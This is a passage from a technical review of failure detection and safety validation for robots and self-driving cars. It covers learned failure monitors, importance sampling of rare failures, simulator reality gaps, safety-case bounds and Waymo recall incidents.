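Gu and colleagues gave the competing methods failed runs as well, so the table does not isolate the value of failure data. For logpZO and RND, they fitted one model to successes and another to failures and used the difference between the two scores. In this comparison, a network trained on the same examples to separate successes from failures generalised better on average than separate models of each. Xu and colleagues' original version, which uses successes alone, might do better or worse on these tasks.

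Gu and colleagues chose the unseen tasks at random from each set, which gave them less room to pick favourable shifts than if they had selected a disturbance by hand. For their physical trial, they designed 13 tasks, recorded 30 successes and 30 failures of each, and again held out three at random. SAFE also had the highest AUROC in this trial, though a simple method that measures distance to stored features came close.

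These AUROCs use the highest score in each run, so an alarm at the last moment counts as much as an early one. Gu and colleagues measured timing separately, by comparing alarms with the moments when people judged that each run had failed or needed help. In simulation, SAFE could raise accurate alarms early in a run, sometimes before the moment people had identified. In two examples from the physical arm, the alarm came only after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped, which was too late to save the attempt, though stopping then may prevent further damage.

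SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step, whereas sampling ten plans to check their consistency makes π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. But SAFE's conformal threshold comes from the tasks used in training, and runs of a new task are not exchangeable with runs of those tasks, so its limit on false alarms is not guaranteed on the new tasks it is meant for.

### Warnings in runs that go well

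A monitor can have a high AUROC and still interrupt the robot all the time. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, recorded activations inside OpenVLA while it attempted five simulated tasks. They tested three changes to the camera image: a black rectangle, a shifted picture and altered colours. The rectangle reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%.

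Mahato and Ren fitted a linear classifier to the activations from one layer, to identify the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed runs with the rectangle, its AUROC was 0.972. A monitor based on how much the robot's actions varied when the image changed slightly had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing. But the classifier was fitted and tested on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so Mahato and Ren describe the result as a retrospective ranking, not a prediction on new runs.

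The same classifier had an AUROC of 0.689 on the displaced picture. None of the 100 runs with altered colours failed, so those runs could not be used to test the classifier on that shift. This is odd, since 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images failed, and it is a reason to treat the success rates with caution.

Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5% of scores from unaltered runs exceeded it. The classifier still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per unaltered run, though warnings were active only 2.6% of the time. Each warning lasted three steps, which implies runs of about 380 steps, long enough for a small false-alarm rate per step to cause several interruptions per run. They measured these rates on the same runs they used to set the threshold, so new runs could produce more false warnings.

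They did not test a validated fallback, but they tried some crude responses in exploratory runs. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.815 when each warning replaced the robot's action with a dummy action, and to 0.740 when the robot repeated its previous action instead. The responses changed what the robot did and therefore what the monitor had to score next, so a detector's results on recorded runs may not hold when its alarms change the robot's actions.

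In the dummy-action runs, the average lead time was 182 steps, although the classifier's task was to recognise the last 15 to 20 steps before a failure. With about ten warnings per run, an early false alarm in a run that later fails for another reason looks like a very early prediction. Lead time is therefore informative only alongside the false-alarm rate in successful runs. The measure also depends on when the failure began, which Mahato and Ren estimated with automatic rules that nobody had checked by hand.

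### Asking a language model

A scene can be odd in meaning even if every object in it is familiar. Suppose a lorry is carrying traffic lights along a motorway. A car's perception system, trained on thousands of images of lorries and traffic lights, recognises both correctly. The planner may then treat the load as a working signal and brake. Reconstruction error and feature distance could both be low, because nothing in the image looks unusual.

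Language models contain general knowledge about how people use such objects. A monitor can list the objects in a frame and query a language model about whether any of them could mislead the car, or it can give the image directly to a vision-language model. Neither method requires examples of the failure, so both are attractive when nobody knows what will go wrong.

Large models are slow monitors because they generate an answer one piece at a time. If an answer takes 2 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres before the answer arrives. Gu and colleagues object to using such monitors for robot arms because of this delay. Agia and colleagues combined STAC with a vision-language model, but Xu and colleagues left that model out of their comparison to keep the method as close to real time as possible.

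One solution is to pair a fast detector with a slow reasoner. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 system by Sinha and colleagues that includes a fast classifier based on language-model embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Such a detector can compare the embedding of the current scene with those of normal scenes. This is faster than asking the model a question because the model doesn't have to write an answer. If the scene looks unusual, the slow reasoner judges whether the oddity matters and which fallback is suitable.

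The vehicle has to keep its fallbacks available while it waits for the answer. The controller in the taxiing study did this by always planning an escape route alongside the intended one. A car could slow down at the first alarm and still be able to pull over or continue once the answer arrives. A false alarm from the fast detector would then cause a slight slowdown instead of an emergency stop.

The pair can have far fewer false alarms than the fast detector alone, but it also misses more dangerous scenes. Suppose the fast detector flags 90% of dangerous scenes and 5% of normal ones, and the slow model confirms 90% of the dangerous scenes it receives and 10% of the normal ones. Together they catch 81% of dangerous scenes, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The slow model receives only the scenes that the fast detector flags, so the fast detector also has to respond to a scene's meaning. An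 autoencoder used as the fast detector would probably not flag the lorry.

RAPT gives a rough idea of how often a slow model is wrong, although its language model was naming the cause of an alarm that had already been raised. With a camera frame and no time limit, the model's first choice was wrong in 4 of 16 cases. That may be acceptable for deciding which part to inspect, but a moving car needs a more reliable answer. A language model also judges whether a scene makes sense, which is different from predicting whether a particular network will misread it. It would probably not help the aircraft that mistook a side stripe for the centreline, because a striped runway on a clear morning is an ordinary scene.

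## Estimating failure rates in simulation and checking them in deployment

Researchers deliberately made the conditions in most of these trials difficult, so the number of failures is a poor guide to how often a system would fail in ordinary use. Estimating that rate requires a model of how likely each condition is. Engineers can then run the system in a simulator under conditions drawn from this model and count the failures. The count applies to the real world only as far as the model does, and a monitor can help check the model during deployment.

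### Failure probability

Engineers control the disturbances in a simulator, such as gusts, sensor noise and the movements of a pedestrian. They give each disturbance a probability distribution, based on recorded data or expert judgement. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, define the failure probability as

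μ = E[1{f(τ) ≥ γ}],

where τ is one whole run, f(τ) measures how close the run comes to failure, and γ is the level that counts as failure. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over runs with the modelled disturbances. The failure probability therefore depends on the model as well as the system. The same car has a higher one if engineers assume that pedestrians step into the road more often.

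The simplest way to estimate the failure rate, μ, is to run N simulations and divide the number of failures by N. The number of failures averages Nμ and has a standard deviation of about √(Nμ), so the relative error is about 1/√(Nμ). An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If 1 run in a million fails, that takes about 100 million runs. At 10 seconds of computing per run, this is 32 years on one processor or 12 days on 1,000. Engineers have to repeat the runs whenever they change the software.

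Engineers need fewer simulation runs to set an upper limit on the failure probability than to estimate it precisely. If none of N runs fails, they can be 95% confident that the probability is below about 3/N, so three million runs without a failure would support a limit of 1 in a million.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let p(τ) be the probability density of a run under the modelled disturbances, and q(τ) its density under a different distribution, called the proposal, that produces more failures. Multiplying and dividing by q(τ) changes nothing:

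μ = ∫ 1{f(τ) ≥ γ} p(τ) dτ = ∫ 1{f(τ) ≥ γ} · [p(τ)/q(τ)] · q(τ) dτ.

The last expression is an average over runs from the proposal, with each failure weighted by w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ). The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the model can.

Suppose a drone crashes whenever a gust is more than 4.75 standard deviations above the average. If gusts follow a bell curve, about 1 gust in a million causes a crash. Engineers could instead draw gusts from a bell curve centred on 4.75, so that half the runs end in a crash. To correct for the extra crashes, they weight each one by how likely its gust is under the original curve relative to the shifted one. A crash at 4.75 counts as 0.0000126 of a crash, and one at 5.5 counts as only 0.00000036, because the shifted curve exaggerates the frequency of stronger gusts even more. Estimating the crash rate with a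 10% error takes about 540 runs this way, instead of 100 million.

Suppose the drone also crashes in gusts more than 4.75 standard deviations below the average. The true failure probability doubles, but the proposal almost never produces such a gust. The estimate stays at half the true value, and it looks reliable because it hardly varies between batches of runs.

Long runs cause another problem. If the proposal changes the disturbance at each of T steps, the weight of a run is a product of T ratios:

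w(τ) = ∏ d(x_t | s_t) / q(x_t | s_t),

where d is the modelled density of disturbance x_t when the system is in state s_t. Even if the square of each ratio averaged only 1.1, the square of the product would average about 190 million after 200 independent steps. A few runs with huge weights would then dominate the estimate.

Delecki and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the proposal depend on the state. For a pendulum that a controller is meant to keep upright, the learned proposal generates disturbances that push the pendulum in the direction it is already leaning. Two small neural networks output the mean and covariance of the disturbance for each state.

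Training such a proposal requires examples of failures, which engineers lack at the start. The method therefore keeps a set of runs and improves it gradually. In each round, it generates new runs from the current proposal and randomly replaces old runs with them, favouring runs that are likely under the model and close to failure. It then fits the proposal to the updated set. A smooth curve replaces the strict boundary between failure and success, so near misses also guide the search.

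Delecki and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems, with 50,000 runs per estimate and 10 estimates per system. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true failure probability.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy method | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
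| Car approaching a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The cross-entropy method here uses the same proposal distribution at every step, whatever the state. On the pendulum, it learned to push in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average and varied little, like those for the drone.

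The values treated as true came from 10 million plain runs. For the pendulum, these would include about 196 failures, which gives the reference value a standard error of about 7%, so the new method's 6% error is too small to distinguish from zero. Plain sampling would need roughly 9 million runs to reach an average error of 6%. Delecki and colleagues claim their method at least halves the variance of the other methods, but for aircraft collision avoidance the average error fell only from 26% to 18%.

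These failures were also 20 to 66 times as likely as a one-in-a-million event, and none of the tests ran a neural network on camera images. The collision avoidance test assumed perfect perception, and the crossing test added errors to the pedestrian's perceived position and speed. With a learned perception system, engineers would also have to model how its errors depend on the scene and persist from frame to frame.

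### Searching for failures

Engineers often want to find failures before measuring how common they are. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of search for failures from estimating their probability. Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail, while most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing sequence with the highest probability. Both can treat the system as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs.

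Searching at random is slow when failures are rare, so these methods guide the search with a score that falls as the system gets closer to failure. A common choice is the smallest distance between two vehicles in a run. For aircraft, Corso and colleagues give the rule that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Software can turn such a rule into a measure of how far a run was from breaking it.

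A search that only minimises distance tends to find implausible failures, such as a pedestrian who sprints at a car from behind a wall. Adaptive stress testing, a method for finding likely failures, therefore rewards the search for the log-probability of each disturbance and penalises it if the run ends without a failure. Suppose either one gust of 4 standard deviations or five successive gusts of 1.5 would bring down a drone. If gusts are independent and normally distributed, the five moderate gusts have about 11 times the probability density of one strong gust and four calm steps, so the search should favour them.

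An overview by the Stanford AI Lab describes a search that made an adaptive cruise control system fail by having the car in front move in complicated ways that random sampling would rarely produce. Another search found failures in an aircraft collision avoidance system by changing only the simulator's random seed. An outside tester could use this approach without the manufacturer revealing how its system works.

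A directed search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. The Stanford AI Lab overview lists as an open question how sure engineers can be that a system is safe if no failure has been found. The 3/N limit does not apply to a directed search, because it holds only when runs are drawn at random from the modelled conditions.

Optimisation also tends to return one failure repeatedly, even if the system has several failure modes. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, replace it with random sampling. If p₀(y) is the probability density of conditions y and J(y) is the cost of the resulting run, here higher for worse outcomes, they sample conditions with a density proportional to

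p₀(y) · exp(J(y)).

The method favours conditions that are both likely and harmful. It runs many sampling processes in parallel from different starting points, so they can find different failure modes. It then adjusts the design to handle the failures found so far and samples again, because a repair can expose a new weakness. In one test, it changed the flight paths of a swarm of drones that had to stay in radio contact in an uncertain wind.

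Dawson and Fan report that their samples cover more varied failures than optimisation does. But the samples don't show how common each failure mode is, because sampling favours modes with higher cost. If one mode's cost is 2 higher than another's, it appears e² ≈ 7.4 times as often, relative to the other, as their probabilities alone would imply. The sampling processes can also be slow to move between widely separated modes, so they may miss a mode that none of them starts near.

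### What a shift does to the estimate

Even a perfect estimate of μ applies only to the modelled conditions. Let P be the distribution of simulated runs and Q that of real ones. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. Failure is one such event, so

|Q(failure) − P(failure)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

If the simulated failure probability is 0.000001 and the total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions is 0.001, the real failure probability could be as high as 0.001001, about 1,000 times the estimate. Suppose 1 real run in 1,000 starts with a film of oil on the camera lens, which always causes a crash, and the simulator does not model oil. The real system then crashes about once in 1,000 runs, however many simulations the engineers have done.

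A monitor cannot measure such a small distance from a few samples. After 1,000 real runs, there is still a 37% chance that none has had an oily lens, and it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Ruling out a distance of 1 in a million would take about three million runs, even if the monitor detected every unmodelled condition immediately. But three million real runs without a failure would support a limit of 1 in a million on the failure rate without the simulator. The stream tests described earlier have the same problem, because the absence of an alarm puts no upper limit on the distance.

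The distance can also be large for harmless reasons. If the simulated tyres have slightly the wrong grip, every real run may differ in small ways from every simulated one. The distance is then close to 1 and the inequality is useless, even if the error in grip doesn't affect safety.

### How a monitor can limit the damage

With a monitor, engineers need the model to be roughly right only for runs that the monitor accepts. Call a run rejected if the monitor raises an alarm in time for the fallback to take over, and accepted otherwise. A run in which the alarm comes too late counts as accepted. The real failure probability is then

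Q(failure) = Q(failure and accepted) + Q(rejected) · Q(failure | rejected).

Suppose that no accepted run is more than c times as likely in reality as in the model. Adding up the probabilities of all the accepted runs that fail gives

Q(failure and accepted) ≤ c · P(failure and accepted) ≤ cμ.

If the monitor rejects a share r of real runs and the fallback fails in a share h of those, then

Q(failure) ≤ cμ + rh.

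For example, suppose the simulated failure probability is 1 in a million and c is 10, so accepted runs contribute at most 0.00001. If the monitor rejects 0.1% of runs and the fallback fails in 1% of those, rejected runs contribute 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. The total failure probability is then at most 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. This is 20 times the simulated rate, but far below the 1 in 1,000 that a total variation distance of 0.001 would allow.

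Without a monitor, c would have to cover every possible run. A single condition missing from the model would make c infinite, because the modelled probability of that condition is zero. If the monitor rejects all runs with the missing condition, they no longer affect c and instead increase r, which operators can observe. Suppose the first winter raises the share of rejected runs from 0.1% to 5%. If the fallback still fails in 1% of them, rejected runs contribute 0.0005 to the overall failure rate, 50 times as much as before. The operators would notice the extra alarms within days and could take the vehicles off the road.

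An anomaly score cannot provide the factor of 10, because the factor depends on how often conditions occur in reality, and the score's reference data do not show that. Suppose heavy spray from lorries affects 1 modelled run in 100,000 but 1 real run in 100 on a winter motorway route. If the reference data include plenty of spray, the monitor accepts these runs even though c is at least 1,000.

Operators can get some evidence about c by counting how often conditions appear in fleet records. If the model puts a condition in 0.1% of runs and it appears in none of 300 real runs, operators can be 95% confident that its real share is below about 1%, or 10 times the modelled share. Combinations of conditions are harder to check because the errors multiply. If ten independent conditions are each 26% more common than modelled, a run with all ten is about 10 times as likely as modelled. Operators also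 can't count a condition that they have no means of recording.

The fallback's failure rate must be estimated separately. Three hundred trials without a failure would support an upper limit of about 1% on that rate, but only if the trials resemble the runs that the monitor will reject. The monitor is designed to reject unfamiliar runs, so testing the fallback in ordinary conditions may overstate its reliability. Lowering the alarm threshold can reduce c, but it also sends more runs to the fallback.

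### Testing the simulator against a real car

The factor c also has to cover errors in the simulator, since a simulated run may end differently from a real one that starts in the same conditions. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) measured these differences with a small model car on indoor tracks and a matching simulation. It tested an end-to-end system, in which one network turns camera images into driving commands, and a modular system that uses lidar and has separate components for perception, planning and control.

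Each system drove in up to four settings: fully real, fully simulated, and two hybrids in which the physical car moved on the track. In one hybrid, all the car's sensor data came from the simulator. In the other, called mixed reality, the simulator added virtual objects to real sensor data. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

| System and course | Fully real | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
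|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles on and just after a turn | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, obstacles on and just after a turn | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The simulator produced failures that did not happen on the real track and missed others that did. On an easier course, neither system failed in any setting, so a comparison on that course alone would have made the simulator look accurate.

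The end-to-end network had learned from real images, so switching to the simulator was itself a distribution shift, which probably explains why it failed on simulated images. In the unfamiliar room, the real background caused the network to fail, but the simulator did not reproduce the change in background well enough to cause the same failure.

Lambertenghi and colleagues traced the modular system's failures to perception by giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles, after which all eight real runs succeeded. Perception had worked better in the simulator than on the track. The simulated car also travelled 30% further than the real one for the same throttle commands, and its left turns had a radius 45% too small. Using the real car removed nearly all of this movement error, but with simulated images the end-to-end system still failed every time on the harder course.

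The samples are small. If the modular system's four failures were distributed at random among its 16 runs, all four would fall in the eight real runs about 4% of the time, so that result is suggestive but not conclusive. The end-to-end system's five failures against none are stronger evidence. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that their simulator's images are not fully realistic, which may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems with full-scale cars and industrial simulators, though of a different size.

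They also point out that researchers have tested many leading monitors only in simulators. A monitor's detection rate can therefore also differ between simulation and deployment. For this reason, RAPT, a monitor for humanoid robots, needed new thresholds set on the physical robot.

### Predicting real failures from a few trials

Real trials are most informative where the simulator is likely to be wrong. In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (Parashar, Garg and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The researchers first simulated 900 starting positions with various levels of noise to find those that led to failure. They then ran 10 real trials from positions that were safe in simulation, chosen to move the block over a wide area.

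The researchers used the simulated and real results to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the risk at untried positions from the results at nearby ones. They then ran another 10 real trials one at a time, refitting the model after each. Each trial was far from earlier ones, in a region that the model currently predicted to be safe.

In 20 new real trials from random positions, a predictor based on simulation alone identified 11% of the failures, while the combined predictor identified 89%. The combined predictor identified fewer of the successes, 82% compared with 91%. The simulator had ignored the limits of the arm's reach, which caused most of the extra failures. With 30 real trials of a small racing car, the simulation-only predictor identified 36% of the failures and the combined predictor identified all of them. Both identified every success. The simulator did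 not model how the car's tyres slipped at high speed.

These results show that a few well-placed trials can reveal a large error in a simulator. But the percentages for the arm imply only 9 failures in the 20 test runs, of which one predictor identified 1 and the other 8. Each experiment also varied only two quantities, such as the speed and width of the car's path, and about half of the test runs failed. Twenty or thirty trials could not cover dozens of conditions as thoroughly, or find a failure that happens once in a million runs.

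### Correcting simulation with paired trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use real trials to correct an average score from simulation. Their method, SureSim, repeats each real trial in the simulator with the same object and starting position. The average difference within these pairs estimates the simulator's bias. In its simplest form, the corrected score is

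average score in extra simulations + average of (real score − simulated score) in the pairs.

In one experiment, a robot arm that had learned to pick up a tomato was tested on other objects. Trials were scored from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. The average score was 0.246 in 60 real trials, 0.188 in simulated copies of those trials and 0.174 in 700 extra simulations. The copies averaged 0.246 − 0.188 = 0.058 lower than the real trials, so the corrected estimate of the arm's average real-world score is 0.174 + 0.058 = 0.232.

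The correction helps only if the simulator predicts which trials will go well. Here the real scores had a variance of 0.104, but the differences within pairs had a variance of only 0.054. With enough extra simulations, the standard error falls from √(0.104/60) = 0.042 for real trials alone to √(0.054/60) = 0.030. Badithela and colleagues use more cautious confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples, and these narrowed from 0.187 to 0.160. They estimate that the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed for this precision by over 25%. In a test with a general-purpose robot model, SureSim reduced the number needed by over 20%.

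In another test of the same robot model, with easier starting positions, the average score in real trials was 0.98. The simulator could not predict which trials would go slightly worse, and its scores had a correlation of −0.05 with the real ones. The differences between real and simulated scores had twice the variance of the real scores, so the simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed. A vehicle ready for deployment is more like this case, because nearly every run succeeds and the important question is when one will fail.

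SureSim also can't confirm a very low failure probability. Even if 60 real trials and their simulated copies all succeed, the simulator could still miss failures that occur in up to 5% of real runs. The guarantee also assumes that the paired trials and the extra simulations come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues had to use digital objects from other collections for the extra simulations, because no large set of real objects with matching digital copies existed.

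### Failures that the monitor misses

The part of the bound for accepted runs contains P(failure and accepted), the probability that a simulated run fails without a timely alarm. Engineers can estimate this probability by running the monitor inside the simulator. If the monitor misses 20% of simulated failures, the contribution of accepted runs in the invented example falls from 0.00001 to 0.000002.

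Engineers can also search for simulated runs in which the vehicle crashes without a timely alarm. Let m be the vehicle's smallest distance from a collision, with negative values for a crash, and let a be the highest anomaly score reached while the fallback still has time to work, minus the alarm threshold. Both m and a are negative in the runs they want to find, so the search can put the two on comparable scales and minimise the larger one. This moves the search closer to a crash if the vehicle passes safely with no alarm, and towards more ordinary-looking scenes if it crashes after a timely alarm. Importance sampling can use the same combined measure to estimate how common these failures are.

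A search like this may find failures caused by flaws in the simulated images rather than by real weaknesses in the monitor. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest replaying failures from simulation with a real car and simulated or mixed sensor data, which would help distinguish the two. Parashar and colleagues similarly run later hardware trials where their predictor forecasts success, because any failure there is one the predictor would have missed.

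Engineers can use alarms from the field to improve the simulator's model of conditions. Suppose that 12 of 100,000 trips trigger alarms because of wet leaves, which the simulator did not include. Engineers can add wet leaves to the simulator with a probability of 0.00012. If the vehicle would fail on 1% of such trips without its fallback, this change raises the simulated failure probability from, say, 1 in a million to about 2.2 in a million.

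If engineers add only conditions that caused alarms to the simulator, it will increasingly cover what the monitor already detects. They also need to review crashes and near misses that caused no alarm, along with a random sample of uneventful trips. A sample of about 3,000 uneventful trips has a 95% chance of including a condition that affects 1 in 1,000 of them, but engineers would still have to recognise the condition.

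Some conditions are missing from both the simulator and the monitor's features. Suppose a new road coating looks like ordinary asphalt but becomes slippery when damp. The simulator has no setting for it, so no search can find the resulting failures. If the monitor uses only camera images, its scores don't change and it accepts every run, and c in the bound is infinite. The simulated failure probability is low and the monitor raises no alarm, but their agreement isn't evidence of safety because both result from the same omission.

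A check that doesn't depend on the camera can still help. The car could compare its predicted braking with its actual braking, much as Farid and colleagues' cost-based test detected wind that did not appear in a drone's images. But someone has to choose to measure braking, and another unknown condition might affect something nobody measures.

### Evidence in a safety case

A safety case argues that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. In the process Hodge and colleagues describe for building one, engineers start with safety requirements for the whole system and work out how each learned component could contribute to a hazard. They then derive requirements for that component, such as a limit on how often a pedestrian detector misses someone. The safety case needs approval before deployment, and the operator must maintain it while the system is in use.

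Simulation results support the claim that failures are rare in the modelled conditions, while monitoring results support the claim that the system usually operates in conditions close to those and that the fallback handles most of the exceptions. The bound combines these results, and each of its quantities needs separate evidence.

| Quantity | Possible evidence | Reason to revise it |
|---|---|---|
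| Failures without a timely alarm in the model | Importance sampling with the monitor running, and searches for missed failures | A new failure mode, or a change to the software |
| Factor c between real and modelled frequencies | Fleet counts of recorded conditions, paired trials and expert judgement | A condition that becomes more common than the model assumed |
| Share of runs that the monitor rejects | Alarms in the field | A rise in alarms |
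| Failure rate of the fallback | Trials in conditions that trigger alarms, and field records | A failed or dangerous fallback |

Hodge and colleagues say that the system must log any breach of its safety requirements during operation, because a breach would invalidate the safety case. They also call for an update strategy that specifies how to respond immediately to an alarm, assess its impact and fix the cause. If alarms became more frequent, the response could be to restrict the vehicles to dry roads while engineers extend the simulator and repeat the estimates.

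The factor c is the least well supported of the four quantities, because part of it always rests on judgement about conditions that nobody has recorded. A safety case that gives only the simulated failure probability and the monitor's AUROC leaves this judgement out. If the safety case also states c and the reasons for its value, reviewers can challenge the judgement and operators know which conditions to count.

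## What incidents in robotaxi fleets show

A robotaxi incident on the road proves that a failure can happen outside simulators and staged trials, where people choose the conditions, but its cause is usually much harder to establish. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, when it decides that its software has a safety defect. The form has one field for the cause and another for any warning that can occur. Neither field has an answer in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), about a towed truck, or *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), about floodwater, so outsiders can't tell whether a monitor on the car raised an alarm.

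Incidents cannot be counted reliably from citations, complaints or recalls, because a car that hesitates at a dark traffic light and then crosses safely causes none of these. Even large disruptions are incompletely recorded. After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo at first gave no public figure for stalled cars, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city told the state regulator that it could not fully determine from its own records how the cars affected emergency response.

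Outsiders usually have to infer that an incident involved distribution shift, because they can't compare the scene with the company's training data. They can't tell from how strange the scene looks, since the data may have included strange-looking scenes and an ordinary-looking one may have caused the failure.

### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas (The Next Web, *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road*, 2026). According to Waymo, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The local news site SFist reported that the water swept the car into a creek.

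Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the software could let a car "slow and then drive into standing water on higher speed roadways" (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads*).

An input monitor could have flagged the flooded road as unfamiliar, but the car's software had already detected the hazard. Another alarm would have helped only if it triggered a stronger response than slowing down. A monitor also can't measure the water's depth from its surface, because a shallow puddle can look much like a deep flood.

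The right response depends on how bad each mistake would be. If driving into deep water is 100 times as bad as stopping for a harmless puddle, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds about 1%. SFist guesses, based on a video posted online, that Waymo had overcorrected because earlier cars had stopped in traffic for small puddles. Stopping can also be dangerous, since a car that stops on a fast road can cause a collision.

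Waymo's interim remedy used weather controls and map changes, rather than the cameras, to keep cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain. Such a check is simple and probably effective, but engineers have to know which condition to exclude. In May, Waymo was still developing the final remedy. It has not said how deep the software estimated the water to be, how far away the car was when it detected the water, or why slowing down seemed sufficient.

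### A power cut and a shared queue

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), and many of them stopped in the road.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is the safest choice. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the outage, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo's Chinmay Jain said at a city hearing that the difficulty came as the outage continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

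A car's request for confirmation works like an alarm that hands the decision to a person. Staffing is manageable if cars need help at unrelated times. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, about four cars need help at any moment, so ten remote workers would rarely all be busy at once.

If a power cut makes each moving car send four requests an hour, the ten workers can still answer only 1,200 an hour, which is enough for 300 moving cars. The other 700 would be standing still, and each request would take about 35 minutes to clear. The change is abrupt, because the workers could keep up with little delay at one request per moving car per hour, but at 1.5, about 200 cars would be standing still, with a delay of 10 minutes.

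These numbers are invented, but the real delays were long too. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car could account for several of these stoppages.

The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach Waymo, according to a hearing summary by the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. Dispatchers made 31 calls, and emergency personnel were on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Crews therefore had trouble getting help when the most cars were stalled.

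Correlated alarms also weaken the earlier bound on the real failure probability. That bound includes a term rh, where r is the share of runs that the monitor rejects and h is the share of those in which the fallback fails. Engineers might measure h on quiet days, when a remote worker answers in seconds. In a power cut, r and h rise together, so using the quiet-day value of h makes the term far too small. Simulating one car at a time would also underestimate h, because cars would never have to queue for a remote worker.

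An input monitor on each car could recognise a dark signal, as Waymo's cars evidently did, but it could not detect that hundreds of other cars were making the same request. Detecting that requires a monitor for the whole fleet. In the invented example, the power cut raises requests from about 8 a minute to as many as 67, so counting them would reveal the problem within a minute or two. The operator would still need a response that doesn't depend on the workers who handle those requests. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over, but some may have had no clear route. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that remote assistance may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats each car as independent.

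Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks in conditions that are still unusual. Waymo has not explained what triggers a request or how many workers were on duty. Axios reported that mobile networks also failed during the outage, and it is unclear how many cars stopped because they lost their connection.

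### School buses after the software fix

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. A robotaxi company knows about this situation before its cars start driving. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into a Waymo car that had stopped for a bus, then driven around it while students were getting off.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes its cars' failure to remain stopped for school buses to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on.

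The buses had not changed, but the software update had moved some familiar inputs out of the model's scope, in Guérin and colleagues' terms. A monitor that compared camera images with earlier data would have given a stopped school bus the same score in July and September. A fixed rule against moving while a stop arm is out could have prevented the error, if the software recognised the arm.

Waymo found the problem by monitoring outcomes across its fleet. It identified the first known case on 22 September, and engineers traced the cause in October after noticing that such events had become more frequent. The company decided on 30 October to issue a fix and finished installing it on 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault but no collisions.

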